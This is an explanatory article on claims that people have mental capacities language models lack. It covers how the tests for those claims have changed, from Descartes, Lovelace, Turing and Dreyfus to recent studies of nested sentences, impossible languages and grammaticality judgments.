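# Mental capacities said to separate people from language models, and how the tests for them have changed

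## What is being compared, and how the claims are argued

A capacity claim is the claim that people have a certain mental capacity and that language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, lack it. Linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have made such claims about grammar and meaning, reasoning, learning from a few examples, planning, understanding what other people believe, self-knowledge, originality, and having a body and goals of one's own. Many of the claims came with a test, and models have since passed a good number of those tests. Defenders of the claims have often responded with a harder test or a narrower definition. Some observers attribute these changes to the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Others think researchers were fixing tests that had never measured the right thing.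 The same disagreement comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human mental ability.

### How a language model works

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

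*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how training corrects those probabilities. The untrained model predicts no better than chance. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next in the text, then adjusts the parameters so that the same context would yield a smaller error. After enough text, the predictions become good enough to generate text. Software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

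Few people use a model in that raw state. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good replies, and on the preferences of human raters. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter from an unchanged core. For reasoning models, developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Those steps contribute to the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results that a Transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once.

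Users usually interact with a model plus a harness, the software that controls the model's memory, its tools and how one call to the model leads to the next. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so if something carries over from last week's conversation, the harness stored it and put it back into the input. Lin points out that the same trained model can be part of very different systems, so a claim like "language models can't do long division" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which model, whether it could write out its steps, and which tools it had.

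### The argument from failure, and its mirror image

Most capacity claims rest on a four-step argument, whether or not their defenders write it out:

1. People have capacity C.
2. Nothing can do task T without C.
3. Language models fail T.
4. So language models lack C.

Some defenders of the distinction add that models will always lack the capacity in question. People who are impressed by the models argue for the opposite conclusion. They say that passing the test requires the capacity and that models pass the test, so models have the capacity.

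Anyone can check whether a model fails task T by running the test, and few people dispute that humans have capacity C. The argument therefore depends mainly on the link between T and C, and capacity claims tend to assume two things about that link. The first is that T needs C, which means that whatever passes T has C. The argument from success requires this claim, but the claim alone doesn't support any conclusion from a failure. For example, winning a spelling bee requires knowing how to spell, but many good spellers lose. Concluding from a failure that a model lacks C requires the converse, that anything with C would pass T under the conditions of the test.

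The conclusion that models will *always* lack C also requires a reason why no later model, training method or harness could remove the cause of the failure. Lin describes how people skip this step by taking a true feature of current systems, such as the next-token objective or the absence of a body, and treating it as an account of what such systems could ever become. People can also reach "always" simply by including some fact about human biology in the definition of C. Millière and Rathkopf note that the impossibility is then logical, so no experiment bears on it.

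Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, or more plainly capacity, and performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence and performance in 1965. The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines capacity as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf prefer a definition that does not presuppose humanlike knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and capacity as the computational ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without the capacity by cheating, or have the capacity but perform badly because of panic. Psychologists use the distinction to interpret both successes and failures in people, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers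 who study language models use it almost exclusively to explain away successes.

### Passing without the capacity

Contamination is the best-known way for a model to pass a test without having the capacity being tested. It occurs when the model's training data includes the test items or close copies of them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case involving tests of whether a reader can track other people's beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached human level on items that researchers had collected from earlier studies, and critics replied that its training data had probably included those items. Another team then wrote a new test from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people.

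New items do not help if the items themselves give the answer away. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote pairs of sentences with the same grammar and different plausibility. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" describes ordinary life; "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" does not. Someone who works out the grammar can say who did what in either. With one or two embedded clauses, three models of early 2025, answering without a chain of thought, did about equally well on both kinds. From three clauses on they did better on the plausible ones, and at six the average gap passed 9 percentage points. Some of their correct answers evidently came from knowing what dogs do to cats. (The picture isn't perfectly clean: on questions about what an action led to, plausibility hurt.)

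In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites as a warning a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse was picking up cues from the people around it.

This suspicion can go too far. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a solution cannot be genuine if it differs from the human one. A network that has learned a general method for adding can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a lookup table of memorised sums cannot, because it fails on a new sum. In their view, what matters about a success is how far it extends to new cases, not whether it resembles human thinking.

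### Failing despite the capacity

The opposite error is to assume that a failure always reveals a missing capacity. Millière and Rathkopf sort the other causes of failure into groups, the most obvious being an extra demand that the test makes. Hu and Frank, whose work they discuss, tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two strings. Models often scored better on the probability comparison. Explaining which sentence is correct takes an additional skill, which some models lacked even though they had the grammar. Millière reports that critics object to this method because nobody can read such probabilities off a person, so models and people are no longer compared on the same measure.

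A model can also fail because it has no room to work. A student who can't do a problem in her head may do it at once with pen and paper, and a model that has to answer in one token is like the student without paper. Interference is another possible cause, as when a small network trained on clock arithmetic has formed a general method but memorised answers still spoil its output.

Unclear instructions also cause problems. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined the n-back task, which involves comparing each letter in a series with the letter n places earlier. In one version, the researchers gave models the same kind of practice people get, using short strings with feedback until two replies in a row were correct. Google's Gemma 2 27B then did better at comparing letters two places apart but worse at three.

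With so many possible excuses, a defender of the models could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by asking whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts. This test is hard to apply. When models did worse at letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet, one side concluded that they lacked a general capacity for analogy, and the other that they were bad at counting positions. Settling the dispute would require knowing what the model does internally.

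Firestone has a more practical answer, which is to level the conditions and see whether the gap survives. He calls this a "species-fair" comparison. Babies drop their toys as though they had never heard of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface; poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. His machine cases concern image classifiers, and they illustrate three ways of levelling:

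- Give the machine a human limit. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers, the alterations that made the classifiers take a cat for a dog also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- Give people a machine's limit. A classifier labels a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle" because it must choose from a fixed list, and people who have to choose from such a list agree with it more often than chance would predict.
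- Give each a task that suits it. People recognise an object from a fragment until the fragment shrinks past a critical size, then abruptly fail. Classifiers seemed to decline smoothly instead, until researchers used fragments that suited the classifiers.

Sometimes a gap remains even when the test is fair, which makes it stronger evidence of a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never the syntax. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could find nothing unfair in the test that would explain the result. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people and a range of language models matching instructions for the same game. With extended reasoning, the models matched or beat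 people at the inference part of the game, but not at the sampling part.

### Nested sentences: one comparison, before and after

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition treat recursion, the nesting of one phrase inside another of the same type, as a hallmark of human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) used verb agreement to test language models on recursion in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". At each verb, they checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

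They tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence lacked "near the cabinet". With those words added, every model got the inner verb wrong more than 50% of the time in the condition where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns ("The keys that the man near the cabinets..."). People in an earlier experiment had also found the inner verb harder, but they did better than chance. A 2022 follow-up made the stronger version of the argument from failure, since it concluded, according to Millière, that Transformers are fundamentally limited in handling long-range nesting.

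The human scores came from 61 Italian psychology students, whose training *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes in detail. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 practice trials that covered every type of sentence in the test, and after every trial the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). GPT-2 got bare sentences, with no sign that there was a task. (The students also read Italian and the models English.)

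Lampinen (2023), whose study Millière discusses, as do Millière and Rathkopf, made the comparison more even by putting several example sentences before each test item, and ran Chinchilla, a newer and larger model. Chinchilla did better than the students had, even in the hardest conditions, whereas the earlier model error rate had been above 50% while people beat chance. The result held on sentences nested more deeply than any the students saw. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that the students were near chance on the first few difficult sentences they met, even after the practice block.

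Both the model and the examples had changed. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-3, also much larger than GPT-2, had failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples. A handful of examples looks like less help, if anything, than 80 practice trials and constant feedback. The finding doesn't show how Chinchilla got its answers, but it means the failure is no longer evidence of a missing capacity, because by the same standard the students would have lacked the capacity during their first few hard sentences.

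A human baseline therefore depends on who is tested and how much help they get. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) took the opposite approach to the Italian study. It gave each person only two practice items, one test sentence and five seconds to answer, so that nobody could learn during the test. Both designs are sound, since trained readers show what people can do with such sentences and untrained readers show how people handle them at first. A model given no examples should be compared with the untrained readers.

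The more common mistake is to compare models with people without testing any people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the charge to critics of neural networks. When people are tested, they often do worse than that picture suggests. In a dispute over whether models understand simple statements worse than people do, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) found that both had trouble with actions that may be mutual, such as kissing.

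### Yes or no, or how much

In tests by Madhusudan and colleagues, models' accuracy on nested sentences without a chain of thought fell in roughly a straight line, from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six, with no depth at which the ability disappeared. Whether a tester reports that models can follow nested sentences therefore depends on the depths tested. A tester who stops at two clauses will report that they can, while one who starts at five will report that they can't. People also get worse as depth increases, and few can follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died".

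Linguists in Chomsky's tradition reply that people know the complete rule but run out of memory when applying it, so their performance is graded even though their capacity is complete. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this distinction doesn't apply to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences. Reasoning models make that argument hard to maintain. Madhusudan and colleagues found that these models were more accurate on nested sentences, although their written steps still showed a preference for the plausible reading over the grammatical one, and sometimes a refusal to answer.

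If a capacity is all-or-nothing, a single clean failure or success can decide whether a model has it, so the answer depends on the choice of test. If it comes in degrees, anyone making a claim about it has to specify how well models do, over what range, and compared with which people. Saying that models will always lack it then means claiming a limit on how well they can ever do, which takes more evidence than a low score. Some capacities may not come in degrees (whether a system has any experience at all looks more like a yes-or-no question), but people often assume that a capacity is all-or-nothing without arguing for it. Lin finds this assumption in the policies of two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. He wants the publishers to ask which tasks are at issue and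 how reliably a given system performs them.

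## Capacities denied to machines before language models

More than three centuries before language models, people were already claiming that machines could not have certain mental capacities. Some of these early writers explained why they thought no machine could ever pass their tests, which many later critics didn't do.

### Descartes on speech and action

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), proposed two tests that would expose a machine built to look like a person and copy human actions as far as possible. The first was speech. He granted that a machine could utter words, perhaps asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he argued that it could never arrange words into a fitting reply to whatever was said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. The second was flexible action. A machine might do many things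 as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge.

Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use on any occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. Life presents too many different occasions for one machine to contain all the arrangements it would need. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for practical purposes, not self-contradictory.

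Descartes also argued that animals don't fail the first test merely because they lack the organs for speech. Parrots and magpies have the organs and still can't converse, while people who are born deaf and mute invent signs. Firestone's "species-fair" comparisons follow much the same logic. Descartes also denied that beating people at one task proves that something has a mind, since a clock keeps time better than any of us. By that standard, animals that beat us at some task would have more reason than we do and would surpass us at everything.

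The weak premise in Descartes's argument is that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. That is true of clockwork, but a digital computer can run any number of programs on the same parts. A follower of Descartes could answer that somebody still has to write each program, which limits what the machine can do just as the number of parts did. This answer fails for machines that get their behaviour from training. Nobody wrote out a language model's replies in advance, and chat assistants now reply fittingly on most subjects. Anyone who keeps Descartes's first test therefore has to accept that they have reason. Descartes himself could have given up the test without changing his mind about machines, because he believed that God creates the reasoning soul separately and that matter could never produce it.

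### Lovelace on one particular machine

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Charles Babbage had designed the engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would take its instructions from punched cards, but never built it. Lovelace's remark appears in Note G, the last of the long notes she added to her translation of an article about the engine. She opened that note by warning that people first overrate new inventions and then undervalue them when they discover the mistake.

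Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce something new, but denied that it would deserve the credit. In Note A, which the encyclopedia article *Note G* quotes, she suggested that it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on. In Note F she observed that one could run arbitrarily invented formulas and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

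Later writers turned Lovelace's remark into a claim about all machines. Turing (1950), following the physicist Douglas Hartree, read it more narrowly. He argued that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think Babbage's engine could think for itself, but did not show that it couldn't. He added that the engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other digital machine, including one that originated things, if such a machine is possible.

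### Turing's list of disabilities

Turing wrote the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Much of the paper answers objections. One family of them has the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", and Turing collected examples of X. Most have a counterpart in current arguments about language models:

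| Turing's X | The dispute today | His answer in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Use words properly | Grammar and meaning | No separate answer |
| Learn from experience | Learning new tasks from little | A machine can observe its own results and change its program |
| Be the subject of its own thought | Self-knowledge | A machine can predict the effect of changes to its own structure |
| Do something really new | Originality | Machines often surprised him |
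| Have as much diversity of behaviour as a man | General intelligence | This only means that machines lack storage |
| Have initiative | Goals of its own | No separate answer |
| Enjoy strawberries and cream | Body and experience | Perhaps possible, but idiotic to attempt |

Turing's list leaves out reasoning and planning, perhaps because people already knew computers could calculate. It does include making mistakes. Turing's opponents thought a machine could be recognized by its accuracy in arithmetic, whereas critics of language models now cite the models' mistakes as evidence that they don't think.

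Turing wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and they are useless for anything slightly different, so he concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like this. Turing compared the mistake to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it's silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from small storage, and until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

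This explains why people would believe the claims whether or not they were true, so it undermines their confidence without showing that they were wrong. Turing knew this and admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

Turing argued that a machine that only works out the consequences of facts can still tell the people who supplied them something new, because a mind doesn't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes it in. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that it does. He expected a critic to reply that any surprise came from a creative act in the observer and was no credit to the machine, and he pointed out that the same is true of a surprise that comes from a book or another person.

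Turing noticed that explaining how a machine might do something it was said to be incapable of seldom impressed anyone, because people thought the method, being mechanical, must be "rather base". This was an early description of what is now called the AI effect. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had gone further in 1949, demanding that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it, so that no sonnet could count as evidence, however good. Turing replied that by this standard no one could know that anyone else thinks.

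### Dreyfus and the argument from rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined actual programs, which few critics had done before the 1960s. According to Brey (2001), he got the chance through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that wanted an assessment of the AI work led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

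Dreyfus thought the trouble lay in the kind of information such programs needed. In betting on horses, for example, age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, but now and then something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel the jockey has just had with the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact that might matter, because nobody can list them all, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He argued that people avoid this problem by keeping such possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

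A second program added to pick out the essential facts would need its own way of telling which facts are essential, and so on without end, unless a programmer drew the distinction. Dreyfus also found a circle in language. The meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words, so a program that must fix every meaning exactly can't fix the first one. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traced the underlying assumption to Plato, who held that real knowledge can be stated in explicit definitions and that cooks who work by taste therefore lack it.

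Almost all the programs Dreyfus criticized were rule-based. Programmers had supplied the symbols and the rules for handling them in the Logic Theorist (which proved 38 of 52 theorems chosen from a logic textbook), the General Problem Solver, the early chess programs and the mechanical dictionaries for translation. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a partial exception because it also learned, and Dreyfus acknowledged that it had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

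Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a scathing critique, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. One example was Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong.

Whether the argument applies to trained networks depends on which conclusion one draws from it. The narrow conclusion is that nobody can write down, as rules about explicit facts, everything a competent person treats as relevant. Language models don't contradict this, because what they treat as relevant comes from training, not from rules someone wrote. If anything, Dreyfus gains some support from the fact that machines became fluent after researchers had stopped trying to write the rules.

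Dreyfus also concluded that digital computers could not do such things at all, and here he was wrong. He put translation that depends on understanding words in context among the activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers, but language models run on these computers and they translate. He allowed for a different sort of machine, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer whose individual components have no simple, easily described function and which works with patterns and vague similarities. That is a fair description of a neural network, but engineers could simulate one on the digital computers they already had. Dreyfus had considered simulating a brain this way and dismissed it as impossible in practice.

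Turing had already drawn the distinction that Dreyfus's broad conclusion needed. He agreed that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. A system can obey laws of behaviour even if nobody can write out rules of conduct for it. For example, exact arithmetic determines the probabilities a trained network outputs, but nobody can state the network's competence as a list of rules.

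Dreyfus also argued in his 1972 book that people can pick out what matters because they have bodies and needs. A model trained on what people wrote may be reproducing the results of that ability without having it, and we can't tell from its fluency alone whether this is the case.

### Chess, and two things people mean by "hard"

Dreyfus was more careful about chess than about language. He predicted that people would always win some games, because programs that prune their search will sometimes discard the winning move. But he called this "only a practical objection", since chess is finite and a machine could in principle calculate it to the end.

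In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence and a temperament, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the guess in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

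The claim that chess requires general intelligence covers every possible way of playing it, including ways nobody has thought of, so a single narrow program that beats everyone refutes it. Saying that chess is hard for current machines is a weaker claim, because it covers only the methods engineers have now. It can be true one year and false the next, and we would learn nothing about intelligence from the change. The weaker claim was plainly true in 1979, and it's easy to see how someone could mistakenly infer the stronger one from it.

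In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. If chess required general intelligence, Deep Blue had to have it, but there was good independent evidence that it didn't. Davis, writing after the earlier match that Kasparov won, had noted that the program could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. It could only produce its next move. People therefore had a good reason, beyond prejudice against machines, to stop believing that chess requires general intelligence.

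Davis thought Kasparov won because he could step outside the game and work out where the program was weak. He expected this power of abstraction to remain far more valuable than Deep Blue's skill, even if a later program won.

Hofstadter later responded to Deep Blue with "so what?", in a 2013 profile by James Somers that Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* excerpts. He wanted to know how people think, and in his view Deep Blue showed nothing about how people play chess. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes Somers's account of how this interest had left him outside a field focused on getting machines to perform by any means. So he hadn't invented the objection to excuse a failed prediction, but he had still been wrong about what a winning program would have to be.

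In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining search with trained networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that chess and Go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out", and AlphaGo's networks and search were rough equivalents of the two.

### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, and readers who doubted deep learning often cited him. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, Kim asked him what frightened him about recent AI. He said it was traumatic to watch "some of your most core beliefs about the world" collapse. He listed supposedly unreachable goals that machines had since reached, including chess with Deep Blue, then Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning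 and AI* traces similar private remarks back to at least 2014, so the change was less sudden than it looked.

He had thought that a machine with human intelligence was hundreds of years away, though never that it was impossible in principle. He told Kim that this impression came from learning to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and from growing up with a feeling for what such rigid machines could do. Turing had described a similar habit of mind in 1950.

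In the 1960s Hofstadter had written a program that produced grammatical sentences from random words, and he decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. By the same standard, he now felt he had to grant some meaning to the words of systems like ChatGPT, because he thought they tracked the world a great deal. He felt he had to grant the systems ideas, thinking and "some degree of consciousness" as well. He called this a slippery slope and admitted that nobody knows where on it we are. He also gave a recent example of a chatbot failing badly, a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He thought the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he expected that to change soon.

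He was most puzzled that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, because he would never have expected deep thinking from such a design. His description is right for the calculation of a single token, but the system as a whole has a loop, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

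## Grammar, meaning and common sense

Someone who says that language models don't really have language may mean that they lack grammar, that their words mean nothing, or that they lack the everyday knowledge people use to make sense of what they hear. These are separate claims, since a system could have fluent grammar without meaning or common sense. Few people now deny that models write grammatical English. The dispute over grammar is more about whether models learn languages the way people do, and whether they can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one when asked.

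### Languages that people can't learn

Noam Chomsky believes that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of innate constraints that rules out most conceivable languages and so lets them learn the rest quickly. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models have no such constraints and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In their view, the models therefore lacked an ability that an intelligent system should have, the ability to say what could not be the case.

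The usual example of an impossible language is one whose rules count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains why linguists care about counting. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. A rule that moved the third word would work here, but it would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" The real rule moves the "will" of the main clause, however many words come before it. Linguists find rules like this everywhere, and they know of no natural language with a rule that only counting can describe.

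Direct evidence that people *can't* learn counting rules is harder to get, since nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers taught a gifted polyglot named Christopher both Berber and Epun, an invented language with "impossible" elements. Later studies looked at whether a brain area that handles syntax responds differently to possible and impossible rules. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) points out that adults in one such study learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Hunter allows for this, since people might use other mental faculties to solve a laboratory puzzle. So "impossible" has to mean something like "would never develop as anyone's native language".

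The essay linked to one experiment on machines, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of neural network learned verb agreement well even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They altered a collection of English text in twelve ways and trained new copies of GPT-2's smallest version on each. The alterations included:

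- shuffling each sentence at random, or in a fixed order that depended on its length;
- shuffling only within short windows of three, five or ten tokens;
- reversing the sentence, or the part of it after a marker;
- removing the verb's ending and putting a singular or plural marker four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

Kallini and colleagues tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models trained on ordinary English, or on a version very close to it, always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles and then shuffles within windows. The gap was much smaller for the reversed languages and minimal for the counting languages, so the researchers tested the counting languages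 separately. A model trained on text where the marker always came directly after the verb predicted the marker more confidently than the models that had to count, though the counting models did learn their rule.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, defended Chomsky. They argued that a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that a shuffle depending on sentence length amounts to many languages at once, so any learner would struggle. Since every learning method does badly on some data, they argued, we can learn nothing from a model's failures on shuffled text, while its success on even some impossible languages shows that it doesn't learn as people do. They counted two impossible languages as clearly harder than English and several as almost as easy. Futrell and Mahowald, who were both on Kallini's team, call this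 a mischaracterisation because *every* impossible variant was harder. Both descriptions fit the same curves, in which English was always easier, but only slightly easier in the cases that linguists find most interesting.

Hunter objects on different grounds, arguing that the experiment compares counting with adjacency. The counting language puts the marker four words from the verb, while the comparison language puts it right next to the verb. But linguists claim that people prefer distant connections that follow phrase structure to distant connections that follow a count. A fair comparison language would put the marker after the verb's object, wherever that falls, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". The objection seems right whichever side one takes, because without such a language the result can't show a preference for phrase structure. As other evidence on that point, Futrell and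 Mahowald cite work in which earlier networks, trained to turn statements into questions, learned a rule about word order, while networks with a more realistic training objective learned the structural rule from the same data.

Later studies extended the test beyond English and disagreed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that the content matched. Nearly every real language was easier for the model than all its own scrambled versions. Italian was very slightly harder than Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped, but the difference wasn't significant. Real languages were not always easier than scrambled versions of other languages, however. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in windows of three.

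Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried six alterations on nine languages and found that the real language was easier for the model in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When they swapped the first and third tokens of every sentence, GPT-2 did not favour the real version in seven of the nine languages. Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of alterations, because Yang's team used mostly heavy shuffles, while swapping two tokens leaves most of a sentence unchanged. Ziv and colleagues also prepared the text and trained the models differently, and they acknowledge that this could have changed the results. They add, reasonably, that a good measure of what is easy for a model shouldn't be so sensitive to such differences.

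*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which separates how well a model learns a language from how quickly it does so. The phrase "equal facility" covers both. The experiment used invented languages of six symbols in which the most recent symbols give no information about the next one, so a learner has to look further back. GPT-2 eventually learned all of them almost perfectly, with an error within 1% of the theoretical minimum. But it took longer than on matched languages with nearby clues, and the delay generally grew as the clues moved further away. A model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides showed no delay, so the slowdown may come from predicting text in order. That would be a similarity to people, who also have to process speech in order.

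"Equal facility" is therefore wrong as a general claim, at least for GPT-2. The weaker claim that models can learn many patterns that don't occur in human languages still stands. All these studies used small models with a design from about 2019, because the test requires training a new model on every language, and larger models might behave differently. If the weaker claim holds for larger models too, it would count against using models as theories of how children learn, which was a large part of Chomsky's point. It wouldn't show that models lack English grammar, just as being able to learn counting languages wouldn't make a person's English worse.

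Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose adjusting models, for instance by limiting their memory for earlier words, until the same languages are hard for models and people. They would then ask what the successful adjustments suggest about human learning, instead of treating the question as a pass-or-fail test.

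### Judging sentences and analysing them

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family whether sentences were grammatical. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, the sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and the models' accuracy was above chance but low. Unlike the human participants, the models gave different answers to the same sentence on different tries and tended to say yes to everything.

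In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reused the same sentences but compared the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of each. The models did well by this measure, and the size of their preferences also tracked finer differences in people's ratings. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that Hu's team had applied one standard to people and another to models, which is the usual objection to comparing probabilities.

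A sentence can also be improbable either because it is ungrammatical or because hardly anyone would want to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, conclude that comparing probabilities is a good test of grammar only when the sentences have nearly the same meaning. Across 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, the differences in probability within pairs tracked people's judgments, but probability did a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across unrelated pairs. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, found that four models gave lower probabilities to grammatical sentences with odd meanings than to ungrammatical ones. They took this as a reason to distrust probabilities altogether as evidence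 of grammar. The result shows that no probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but not that the models fail to represent the difference, because a single number that mixes grammar with plausibility would give this result either way.

Scoring has also caused problems. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* rechecked models' free-form answers from a later comprehension study by Dentella's group and found that the original scorers had marked 25% of them too harshly or incorrectly. It also examined an earlier set of grammaticality questions for which researchers had decided the correct answers without asking any people.

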